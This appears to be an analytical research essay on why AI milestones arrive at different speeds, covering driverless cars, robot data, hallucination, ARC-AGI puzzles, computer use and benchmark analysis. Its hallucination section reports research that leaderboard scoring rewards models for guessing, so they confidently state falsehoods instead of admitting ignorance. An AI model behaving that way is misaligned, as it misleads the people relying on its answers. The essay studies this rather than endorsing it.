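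Checking the result also takes longer. A company whose cars have had no serious crash needs about 14 million miles before it can be 95% confident that they beat the human rate, because at that rate the chance of driving so far without a serious crash is e^(−0.21 × 14.3), or about 0.05. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover that distance in under a month. A newcomer with 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need almost two years. Checking that one trip ended safely is as easy as checking that a program passed its tests, but showing that a car is safe enough takes millions of miles. Wei's five properties of a checkable task mostly concern single answers, so they don't account for this extra testing.

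Requiring high reliability makes software milestones harder to reach too. With METR's usual β of 0.6, a task that a model completes 99% of the time has to be about 200 times shorter than one it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would then reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. These figures extrapolate well beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%, because measuring that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If so, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays a software milestone by 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years at four months each.

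Much of the apparent difference between driving and programming thus comes from their different pass marks. Driving would have been an early success if customers accepted taxis that crashed every 1,000 miles, and no one would have won a programming medal that required a million correct programs in a row. In the toy model, a stricter pass mark raises a milestone's difficulty D even though the activity is the same.

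### Why robots lack training data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates how far robots lag behind large text-and-image models in training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at everything used to train those models. Robots need video paired with the exact commands that moved the robot's motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year's worth.

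People produce most of this data by remote control, guiding a robot through a task such as folding a towel again and again. Goldberg also considers two cheaper sources:

- **Simulation** works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because grip depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape that are very hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
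- **Online video** is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube. But software can't yet recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture, and Goldberg does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg's preferred source of data is robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Goldberg says that Ambi and Waymo got their machines working by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as hand-written planning methods that engineers can test part by part. Once the machines work well enough to earn money, they collect the data that improves them. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but his company's figures show that working robots can collect more than five years of data per calendar year.

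Goldberg remarks that at current rates a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This illustrates the size of the data gap but isn't a serious forecast, since companies are collecting data faster every year. A total that started at 22 years' worth and doubled annually would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 12 years. Goldberg's figure also assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, which recent experiments give some reason to doubt.

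### What robots learned from a few hours of practice

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household tasks, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five events. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company attempted them with π0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its researchers had already trained π0.6 on many robot tasks. They collected under nine hours of new data for most of Holson's tasks and fine-tuned the model on each.

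The robots completed the gold-level tasks in three events: opening a self-closing door and going through it, using a key, and washing a greasy pan. In the other two events they completed only the silver-level task, such as turning a sock inside out, because the gold-level task was impossible for their hardware. One of those gold-level tasks required reaching inside a shirt sleeve narrower than the robot's gripper.

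On average the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a model that had been trained only on images and text, without the earlier robot training. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average.

| Earlier training | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text only | 0% | 9% |
| Images and text, then many robot tasks | 52% | 72% |

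These results are useful because an outsider chose the tasks, which reduces the bias from developers picking targets they expect to hit, although the company still chose to take up the challenge. The comparison also separates the effects of targeted and general training. A few hours of practice on one task helped a good deal after general training on robots, but achieved nothing without it. In the toy model, housework depends on a different general capability, G, from the one that rises when developers train on text.

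A success rate of 52% is still far from what a household needs. If a task has ten steps and each must go right, a robot that finishes 52% of the time gets each step right about 93.7% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time, so its error rate per step must fall from 6.3% to 0.1%, which means halving about six times. Physical Intelligence says it had not tried to make the robots as reliable as possible and that the work was not a focused research project.

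Robots do better in narrower commercial jobs. Physical Intelligence quotes its partner Ultra, a warehouse robot maker, as saying that π0.6 packed customers' orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people would have stepped in for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Data from one company's robots can also improve the shared model. When Physical Intelligence added data from another partner, Weave, to the general training, Weave's robots needed half as many interventions.

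General training may be starting to replace training for single tasks, as it did in contests. According to Live in the Future, a 2026 model called π0.7 matched Physical Intelligence's own specialised models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that adding video of people at work roughly doubled performance in some of the company's tests, which suggests that Goldberg may have been too pessimistic about video. All these results come from Physical Intelligence or its partners, which choose which tests to publish. An outside tester using unfamiliar homes and clothes might find lower success rates.

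### Have robots simply had less effort?

Robots have had far less data to learn from than language models, and someone who holds the effort view can reply that this explains their slower progress. Physical Intelligence, for example, interprets Moravec's paradox as largely a problem of scarce data. On this account, language models seem capable because people spent decades filling the web with text, and robots would seem capable too if they had as much to learn from.

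| System | Approximate experience |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on text and images | 100,000 years |
| Waymo's driverless cars, to June 2026 | 1,000 years |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots | 22 years |
| Largest remote-control dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 1 year |

The figure for Waymo assumes an average speed of 30 miles an hour. The ranking fits the effort view well, since the systems with more data are also more capable. But having more data is partly a result of success. Waymo drove only about 50 million of its 271 million driverless miles before 2025, and by then its cars were already safer than human drivers on IIHS's measure. It needed far less than 1,000 years of driverless experience to reach that level, though it also had years of supervised driving and simulation.

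The comparison is less lopsided in money. Waymo's $27 billion is more than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI spent on all its research and development in 2025, although leading language-model companies now spend much more per year than Waymo has. But OpenAI trains one model for thousands of uses, so only a small part of its budget goes to any one contest. Far more money has therefore gone specifically into driving than into olympiad mathematics, and lack of effort is a poor explanation for driving's slow progress.

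The reply is stronger for household robots. Closing Goldberg's gap by brute force would take a hundred thousand years of data, or about 877 million hours. If operators earned $30 an hour, their wages would total roughly $26 billion, close to what Waymo has raised, and the robots would be a further expense. If each robot ran for 2,000 hours a year, 100,000 robots would need more than four years to collect the data.

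So the gap is large, but the biggest technology companies could afford to close it, and nobody has tried to do so this way. They may be right not to try, since the first few hundred years of data might be enough, or even 100,000 years might not produce a reliable robot. Until somebody collects much more data, nobody can tell how much of the delay in housework comes from the difficulty of the task and how much from the lack of data.

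However, the lack of data is also a kind of difficulty. Language-model developers got most of their text almost free because people had written it for other reasons. A robotics company has to pay for each hour of data, which makes housework harder for current methods. Robots have had less training, as the effort view holds, but the difficulty view can explain why. A method that learned movements from ordinary video would quickly reduce the difficulty, which is a reason not to treat it as intrinsic.

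### Why language models still state falsehoods

Physical obstacles can't explain all of the slow progress, because language models also have trouble with factual accuracy, which is an entirely digital task. They sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one leading model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

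Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace the problem to two stages of training. They prove that pretraining leads to some errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, in which the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a high enough probability. Then

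error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is about 0.003. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is 0.01, it must give false birthdays at least 18.7% of the time. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their date of birth. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

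A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Developers could teach it to do so in later training, and often try to. According to Kalai and colleagues, they mostly fail because the benchmarks they care about give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

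Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the 30 right and scores 76. The second model ranks higher on the leaderboard despite making 24 false statements, so a developer who wants a good ranking will train its model to guess.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmark builders to change the scoring of the main tests. They think that adding more tests of hallucination won't help while the most prominent benchmarks still reward guesses. For instance, if a wrong answer cost w points, guessing would pay only when the chance p of being right satisfied

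p − w(1 − p) > 0, or p > w/(1 + w)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is three points, when it is more than 75% sure.

Guessing is useful in a programming contest, where the judge discards wrong programs without penalty, but it's a bad way to answer a person's medical question. Training that rewards any correct attempt could therefore bring contest milestones forward and delay a milestone for factual reliability. The toy model leaves out this effect because it assumes that training aimed at one task never makes another worse.

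The evidence for slow progress is weaker for factual accuracy than for driving. Kalai and colleagues tested the birthday question in May 2025 on a model that did not search the web, so their result can't show how often the models of late 2026 are wrong. An error rate also depends heavily on the questions, because the same model will look reliable on famous people and unreliable on obscure ones. Kalai and colleagues mainly explain why the errors persist, and nobody has yet shown that changing how major benchmarks are scored would remove most of them.

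If they are right, factual accuracy supports the effort view more than driving or housework does. Developers have worked on hallucination for years, but the tests they use to compare their models have worked against that effort. Models can learn to withhold an answer, as OpenAI's did in 2025 on the olympiad problem it couldn't solve. But a model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and nobody would use it. It is harder for a model to be both informative and reliable.

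Long answers, like long drives, require greater reliability because they give the model more chances to make a mistake. If an answer contains 20 factual claims and each is 99% likely to be true, about 18% of answers contain at least one mistake. To bring that down to 1%, the model needs to be right about each claim 99.95% of the time, a twentyfold cut in its error rate. Training it to admit uncertainty can remove some of those errors. For a fact that appears once in the training text or not at all, the model also has to look up the answer and judge whether the source is right.

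## Do skills improve only when developers aim at them?

Developers have worked on driving and robots for many years, so neither shows what happens to a neglected skill. On the effort view, a neglected skill should lag while models get better at other things, and it should improve soon after developers start working on it.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a good test of the first prediction. Language models did badly on them for years while improving on most other tests, and the leading AI companies adopted them as a standard test only in 2025. Developers were also late to take up computer use, which means operating ordinary software by mouse and keyboard. The second prediction is harder to test, because outsiders rarely know what developers have left out of training.

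### Five years of low scores

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a model can't just memorise answers. The rules rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests.

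On the ARC-AGI puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% four years later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Programs built specifically for the puzzles did better. A 2020 contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and the winning program scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. A 2024 contest with over $1 million in prizes drew 1,430 teams. Its breakthrough technique, test-time training, in which a model trains on each new puzzle's examples before answering, raised the score to 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a score of 55.5% for a team called MindsAI.

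Specialists led the general models by a wide margin in both years, as we would expect if focused effort sets the order of milestones. But in 2020 hundreds of teams left most of the puzzles unsolved, and two more contests in 2022 and 2023 mostly produced variations on the winning method. The prize money was tiny compared with an AI company's budget, so these years show only that effort on a small budget was not enough.

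Two very small systems show how far targeted work can go with almost no general capability. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It had no pretraining on text, yet it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score. CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters, trains from scratch on each puzzle's examples alone and scores 20%. On the harder second version of the test, the two systems scored 8% and 4%, respectively. In the toy model, this looks like a targeted gain with a ceiling high enough to solve many of the easier puzzles but few of the harder ones.

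The general models caught up in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the test's public training puzzles and said only that it had used three-quarters of them. ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training for comparison.

The o3 that OpenAI released four months later scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI confirmed that this model differed from the preview version. The drop could be due to less computation or other changes to the model, so we can't tell from it how much the training puzzles contributed.

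ARC Prize attributes most of the improvement to a new method, long reasoning before answering. It reports that in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning. If that is right, earlier models scored low both because developers had neglected the puzzles and because the puzzles were hard for the methods of the time. OpenAI had a better method and trained on the puzzles in the same year, so the effects of the two on o3's score can't be separated.

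### How developers could have trained for the format

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its puzzles require combining several rules or applying them in sequence. People need about five minutes per puzzle, and at least two untrained people solved each one. Leading models went from almost no success to near-perfect scores in 16 months.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
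|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 3% or less |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's contest | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| July 2026 | Best score | 92.5% |

NVARC was a specialised system with 4 billion parameters, trained on artificial puzzles. Gemini, a general model, overtook it almost immediately, though the comparison is loose because the contest used its own private puzzles and NVARC cost about $0.20 per puzzle and Gemini $0.81. Poetiq's software aimed test-time compute at this one kind of task without changing the model. It made Gemini propose and revise solutions repeatedly, which raised the cost to about $31 per puzzle.

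Developers could also have trained for the format without seeing the private test puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple method in which a developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that a private puzzle would usually resemble one the model had practised. The method works because the answers are easy to check, so it fits the third view as well as the effort view.

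ARC Prize believes something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents each grid as rows of numbers and doesn't mention colours or the name ARC-AGI, but Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers.

This shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, but it is weak evidence that Google trained for the test. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so Gemini could have learned the colours in pretraining from programs and discussions that use them. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped. The jump from 3% to 92.5% therefore fits the prediction that performance improves rapidly after developers take up a task, but it doesn't show that their attention caused the improvement.

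### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was harder to prepare for. It replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves. It has 25 public demonstration games and 110 private ones. The designers gave the private games different mechanics because they no longer trusted private puzzles that resembled the public ones.

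Players score more if they need fewer moves. The score for a level is

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of moves a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt and a is the number the AI system needed. A cap stops the score from rising much above the human level. A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The system is stopped at that point and scores zero if it hasn't finished. Later levels also count for more than earlier ones.

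The best score at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In games with five levels, a system could get that score by finishing only the first level of each with nearly four times as many moves as a person. A system that finished every level with 26% more moves than a person would score about 63%. Because the ratio of human moves to the system's moves is squared, moderate gains in efficiency can raise the score sharply and make improvement look abrupt.

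The software around the model, often called a harness, also made a large difference, so some of what looked like a missing skill was an effect of the test conditions. OpenAI investigated after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a private set of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only brief notes and a record of moves, and dropped the oldest part of that record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no new training.

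A harness built for particular games can raise scores much further, but the gain may carry over only to similar games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 99% with unchanged Claude models. The harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. ARC Prize has not verified the result, which comes from public games that anybody can study in advance. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a second model and kept the better score. The result shows that the models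 had more of the necessary ability than the official scores suggested, but it does not show how they would do on unfamiliar games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with ARC Prize's standard harness. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored up to 99.9%. In one run with that harness, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

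ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. In July, OpenAI said it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, which suggests that it had not put much work into the format before then. Astra appeared little more than a month after OpenAI published its investigation, which left little time for a large new training programme. But OpenAI could have started one earlier, and it could have generated thousands of practice games.

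Astra's results at different reasoning settings are also ambiguous. With its reasoning preserved, it scored 98.6% at the highest setting and 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that heavy practice on a type of puzzle can remove most of the need to adapt while solving it, so practice on similar games could explain why Astra's score barely changed. But a strong general model might also need little extra reasoning for games that people finish in a few minutes, and it can still learn from the moves it makes.

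High scores have come sooner on each new version of ARC-AGI. A general model took about five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, but the best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 92.5% within 16 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 reached 62.7% in less than six months. If effort alone set the pace, these times would be similar unless developers tried much harder on each version. Rising general capability is a simpler explanation, since models were already stronger when each new version came out. But developers also had more reason to try after 2025, when four leading companies began publishing ARC-AGI scores with their new models.

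### Learning to use a computer

Language models could write programs long before they could reliably click through a spreadsheet's menus. The OSWorld benchmark tests the ability to use software this way, with simple tasks in ordinary programs. When it was released in April 2024, people completed about 72% of its tasks and the best AI system about 12%.

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, reports that the leading system a year later scored 42.5% on tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. At that time, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people roughly an hour. He argues from this contrast that a time horizon measured on programming is weak evidence of how models perform on other work, even work on the same computer.

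Ho expected the best OSWorld score to pass 85% by the end of 2025. Progress was quick but slower than Ho expected, and Anthropic reported 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. METR's comparison of fields had also found that computer-use ability was low but improving quickly.

The effort view can explain why computer use lagged behind coding and then caught up. Web text includes vast amounts of code but few records of what people clicked and why, so models learned much less about using software than about writing code during pretraining. Developers then bought practice environments for office software. The difficulty view can also explain this pattern, because a model that operates a screen must read images and recover from its own wrong clicks, and general improvements in vision and reasoning would help with both.

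A new gap quickly appeared on a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, where the score for completing tasks in full was 20.6% in June 2026. This measure is strict because a system must get every step right. If each task had ten equally difficult steps, a system would complete 20.6% of tasks by getting each step right about 85% of the time. To complete 90%, it would need to get each step right 99% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model set a new record in computer use, but this is the developer's own assessment.

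Performance on ARC-AGI and computer use improved quickly after developers became interested in them, which fits the effort view's first prediction. But neither case includes an equally capable model that wasn't trained for the task, so the improvement might have come from general progress that would have happened anyway.

### Skills that improved without an obvious push

If skills improve only when developers target them, a model should do badly at a task its developers never thought about. Working out where a photograph was taken seems like such a task, because it is not an obvious product for an AI company to develop. It requires combining clues such as vegetation, road markings and building styles. Language models still became good enough at it for researchers to build a benchmark, GeoBench.

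Ho and colleagues found that on some tests, including GeoBench, Google's Gemini models did better than their overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse. If general capability alone determined this skill, both families would score closer to the predictions. Google may have trained on more photographs, or put more work into vision generally, without trying to improve at identifying locations.

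Nobody outside the companies can be confident that developers didn't deliberately train models to locate photographs. Many photographs online have a place name in the caption, so ordinary pretraining includes something close to location practice. When a photograph's coordinates are known, a program can also score a guess by measuring how far off it was, so a developer could easily add such problems to reinforcement learning and never mention it. The most defensible claim is only that models got better at locating photographs without any announced effort.

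A game released after a model's knowledge cutoff gives somewhat better evidence, because the model can't have read guides to it. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in one such game, the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. The model could have read about the first *Slay the Spire*, though, and one recorded success doesn't show how often it would win.

Epoch AI proposes testing this more systematically by finding an unusual benchmark that developers can't have trained on and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Famous benchmarks are a poor substitute, since many probably became famous because the best models failed them.

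### What benchmark scores have in common

Researchers can also look for the effects of effort in many benchmark scores at once. They often begin with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. Ho and colleagues' equation for benchmark scores comes from this method, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same equation to single mathematics questions. Each question also has a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When the discrimination is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. When the discrimination is 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance.

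Researchers estimate all three quantities together by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded answers. They can then compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method to put models from different years on one scale.

The method needs adjusting when a model can score points by guessing or when flawed questions prevent anyone from scoring 100%. Epoch AI first rescales such scores as

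adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

with negative values set to zero. If guessing would earn 25% and the highest attainable score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

A gap between a model's predicted and actual scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on programming, can be a sign of unequal effort among developers. Effort they all share doesn't create a gap and only makes the test look easier.

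Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on its data for benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. It gave positive weight to every benchmark, and similar weights to science questions, programming, mathematics and games. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so Epoch AI calls this component general capability.

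The next component was much smaller. Its largest weights were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work over many steps | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
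| VPCT | Predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it is good at acting over many steps but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's public emphasis on coding agents, and it suggests that this emphasis helped Claude more with computer use than with mathematics.

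This evidence is modest because Epoch AI found the component only borderline significant compared with components from random data. Many models had also not taken many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

A profile like this need not last. Claude's scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose steeply during 2026. Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics, or general progress may have made up for the earlier neglect. In either case, Claude's weakness in mathematics in 2025 was a poor guide to how difficult the subject would be for later Claude models.

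Like the correlations between benchmarks, the large first component may reflect one ability, work on many separate skills, or the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that these correlations look higher when the models span many years, and that benchmarks covering a short period may disagree more about which models are best.

In the same data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores in each category depended mainly on training for that category, the difference would probably be larger, unless all developers had improved every category at a similar pace.

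Researchers disagree about how many distinct abilities AI models have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes the disagreement to weaknesses in the studies' foundations, including tests that may not cover every relevant ability. This kind of analysis can't reveal a skill that none of the tests measures, and the skills developers neglect are the most likely to lack a test.

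### Does practice in one subject help with others?

Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can choose what a model is trained on. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) first tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had gained little in the other areas.

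The models differed in too many ways for that comparison to show why. Huan and colleagues therefore trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some learned by imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general skill. Imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

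The experiment is good evidence that transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject. It also complicates the effort view, because if reinforcement learning on mathematics raises other skills, then some of the effort developers put into contests is also general training that benefits neglected subjects.

Other work finds less transfer, as the Nemotron-Cascade experiments did between contest programming and software repair. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, suggest how to reconcile these findings. They assembled about 92,000 checkable problems in six areas and compared training within an area with training in others. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved readily with training in other areas. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning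 about tables are rarer in that text, and improving at them required training on those specific areas.

On this account, reinforcement learning in one subject helps a model use what it already knows about another, but can't supply knowledge that pretraining left out. Practice on mathematics might then improve contract drafting, because the web is full of contracts, but it wouldn't teach the model how one company's private software works. Chollet and colleagues similarly argue that reasoning models do well where their pretraining covers the subject and answers can be checked exactly.

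The transfer experiments used models much smaller than those that win olympiads, and most covered subjects with checkable answers. A larger model might transfer more because it already knows more, or less if its developers have already trained it on most of the subjects that could benefit. Models that reason and code well don't seem to write well automatically, judging by OpenAI's admission about the writing in GPT-5.2.

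### Where progress sped up

Epoch AI's study of acceleration comes closest to comparing targeted and neglected skills over time. Progress in AI seemed to quicken around late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models. Epoch AI asked whether this was true of four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- METR's time horizon for software tasks, on a logarithmic scale;
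- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier results, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the following six months, added another result and repeated the process. Testing curves on results they weren't fitted to reduces the advantage of complicated curves that merely follow past fluctuations.

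The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on it did not accelerate because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which developers have explicitly targeted and can check automatically. Both the effort view and the checkable-answers view predict this pattern. But WeirdML V2 also requires programming, so a broad rise in coding ability should have improved its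 scores too.

However, scores on WeirdML V2 kept rising at their earlier pace. Untargeted skills can therefore improve, contrary to the strictest version of the effort view, but perhaps more slowly than skills that developers work on. In the toy model, suppose general progress adds 10 points a year to every skill and targeted skills rise by 20 to 30 points a year in total. Targeted training then accounts for half to two-thirds of their growth. Over three years it puts them 30 to 60 points ahead of untargeted ones, enough to overcome the 15-point difference in difficulty between tasks A and B.

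That estimate depends heavily on one benchmark. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace. The three accelerating measures are also not fully independent, because the capabilities index includes several of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. The release of reasoning models changed several things at once, including how much computation models used while answering. A model with five attempts and no tools may benefit less from that extra computation, regardless of what its developers trained it on.

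Scores on ARC-AGI are some evidence that skills can improve without developers aiming at them. Its puzzles have little to do with programming contests or commercial products, but scores rose sharply soon after reasoning models appeared. This would be strong evidence that reasoning ability transfers widely if developers had not trained for the format, but if they had, it would be another case of targeted effort on a checkable task. A company could settle the question by publishing scores for two otherwise identical models, only one of which had been trained on ARC-like puzzles.

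## What the cases imply for automating AI research early

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it has already met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). Developers have strong motives for this work because coding models bring in revenue and help laboratories build their next models.

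Targeted training worked quickly in contest programming, but Google spent 11 years on driverless cars before the public could hail one. Whether focused effort will automate AI research early depends on how much of that research resembles contest programming and how much resembles driving.

### The parts of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks across six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. It is meant to keep forecasters from tracking only what is easy to measure, such as computing power or scores on coding tests. Dividing the work into four broader parts is enough to compare it with the earlier cases.

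| Part of the work | Can anyone check it? | Cost of feedback | Available data | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and speeding up code | Usually, with tests and a timer | Seconds or minutes | Vast amounts of public code | Programming contests |
| Running experiments | Yes, if the goal is a score | Hours on one processor to weeks on a large cluster | Mostly private company records | Contests for small experiments, driving for large ones |
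| Choosing what to try | Only after somebody has tried it | A whole project | Papers, which seldom describe abandoned ideas | Posing new problems in mathematics |
| Judging results | Partly, but experts disagree | Hours or days of an expert's time | Published reviews | Proofs in ordinary prose |

Large experiments resemble driving because an agent can't be allowed to fail many times while it learns. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a small model, but no company can afford thousands of failed full-scale training runs.

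A judgment about research results is harder to check than an olympiad proof, because experts often disagree about what counts as good research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). A developer who trained a model on such verdicts would often be rewarding luck.

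### Software that an agent can test for itself

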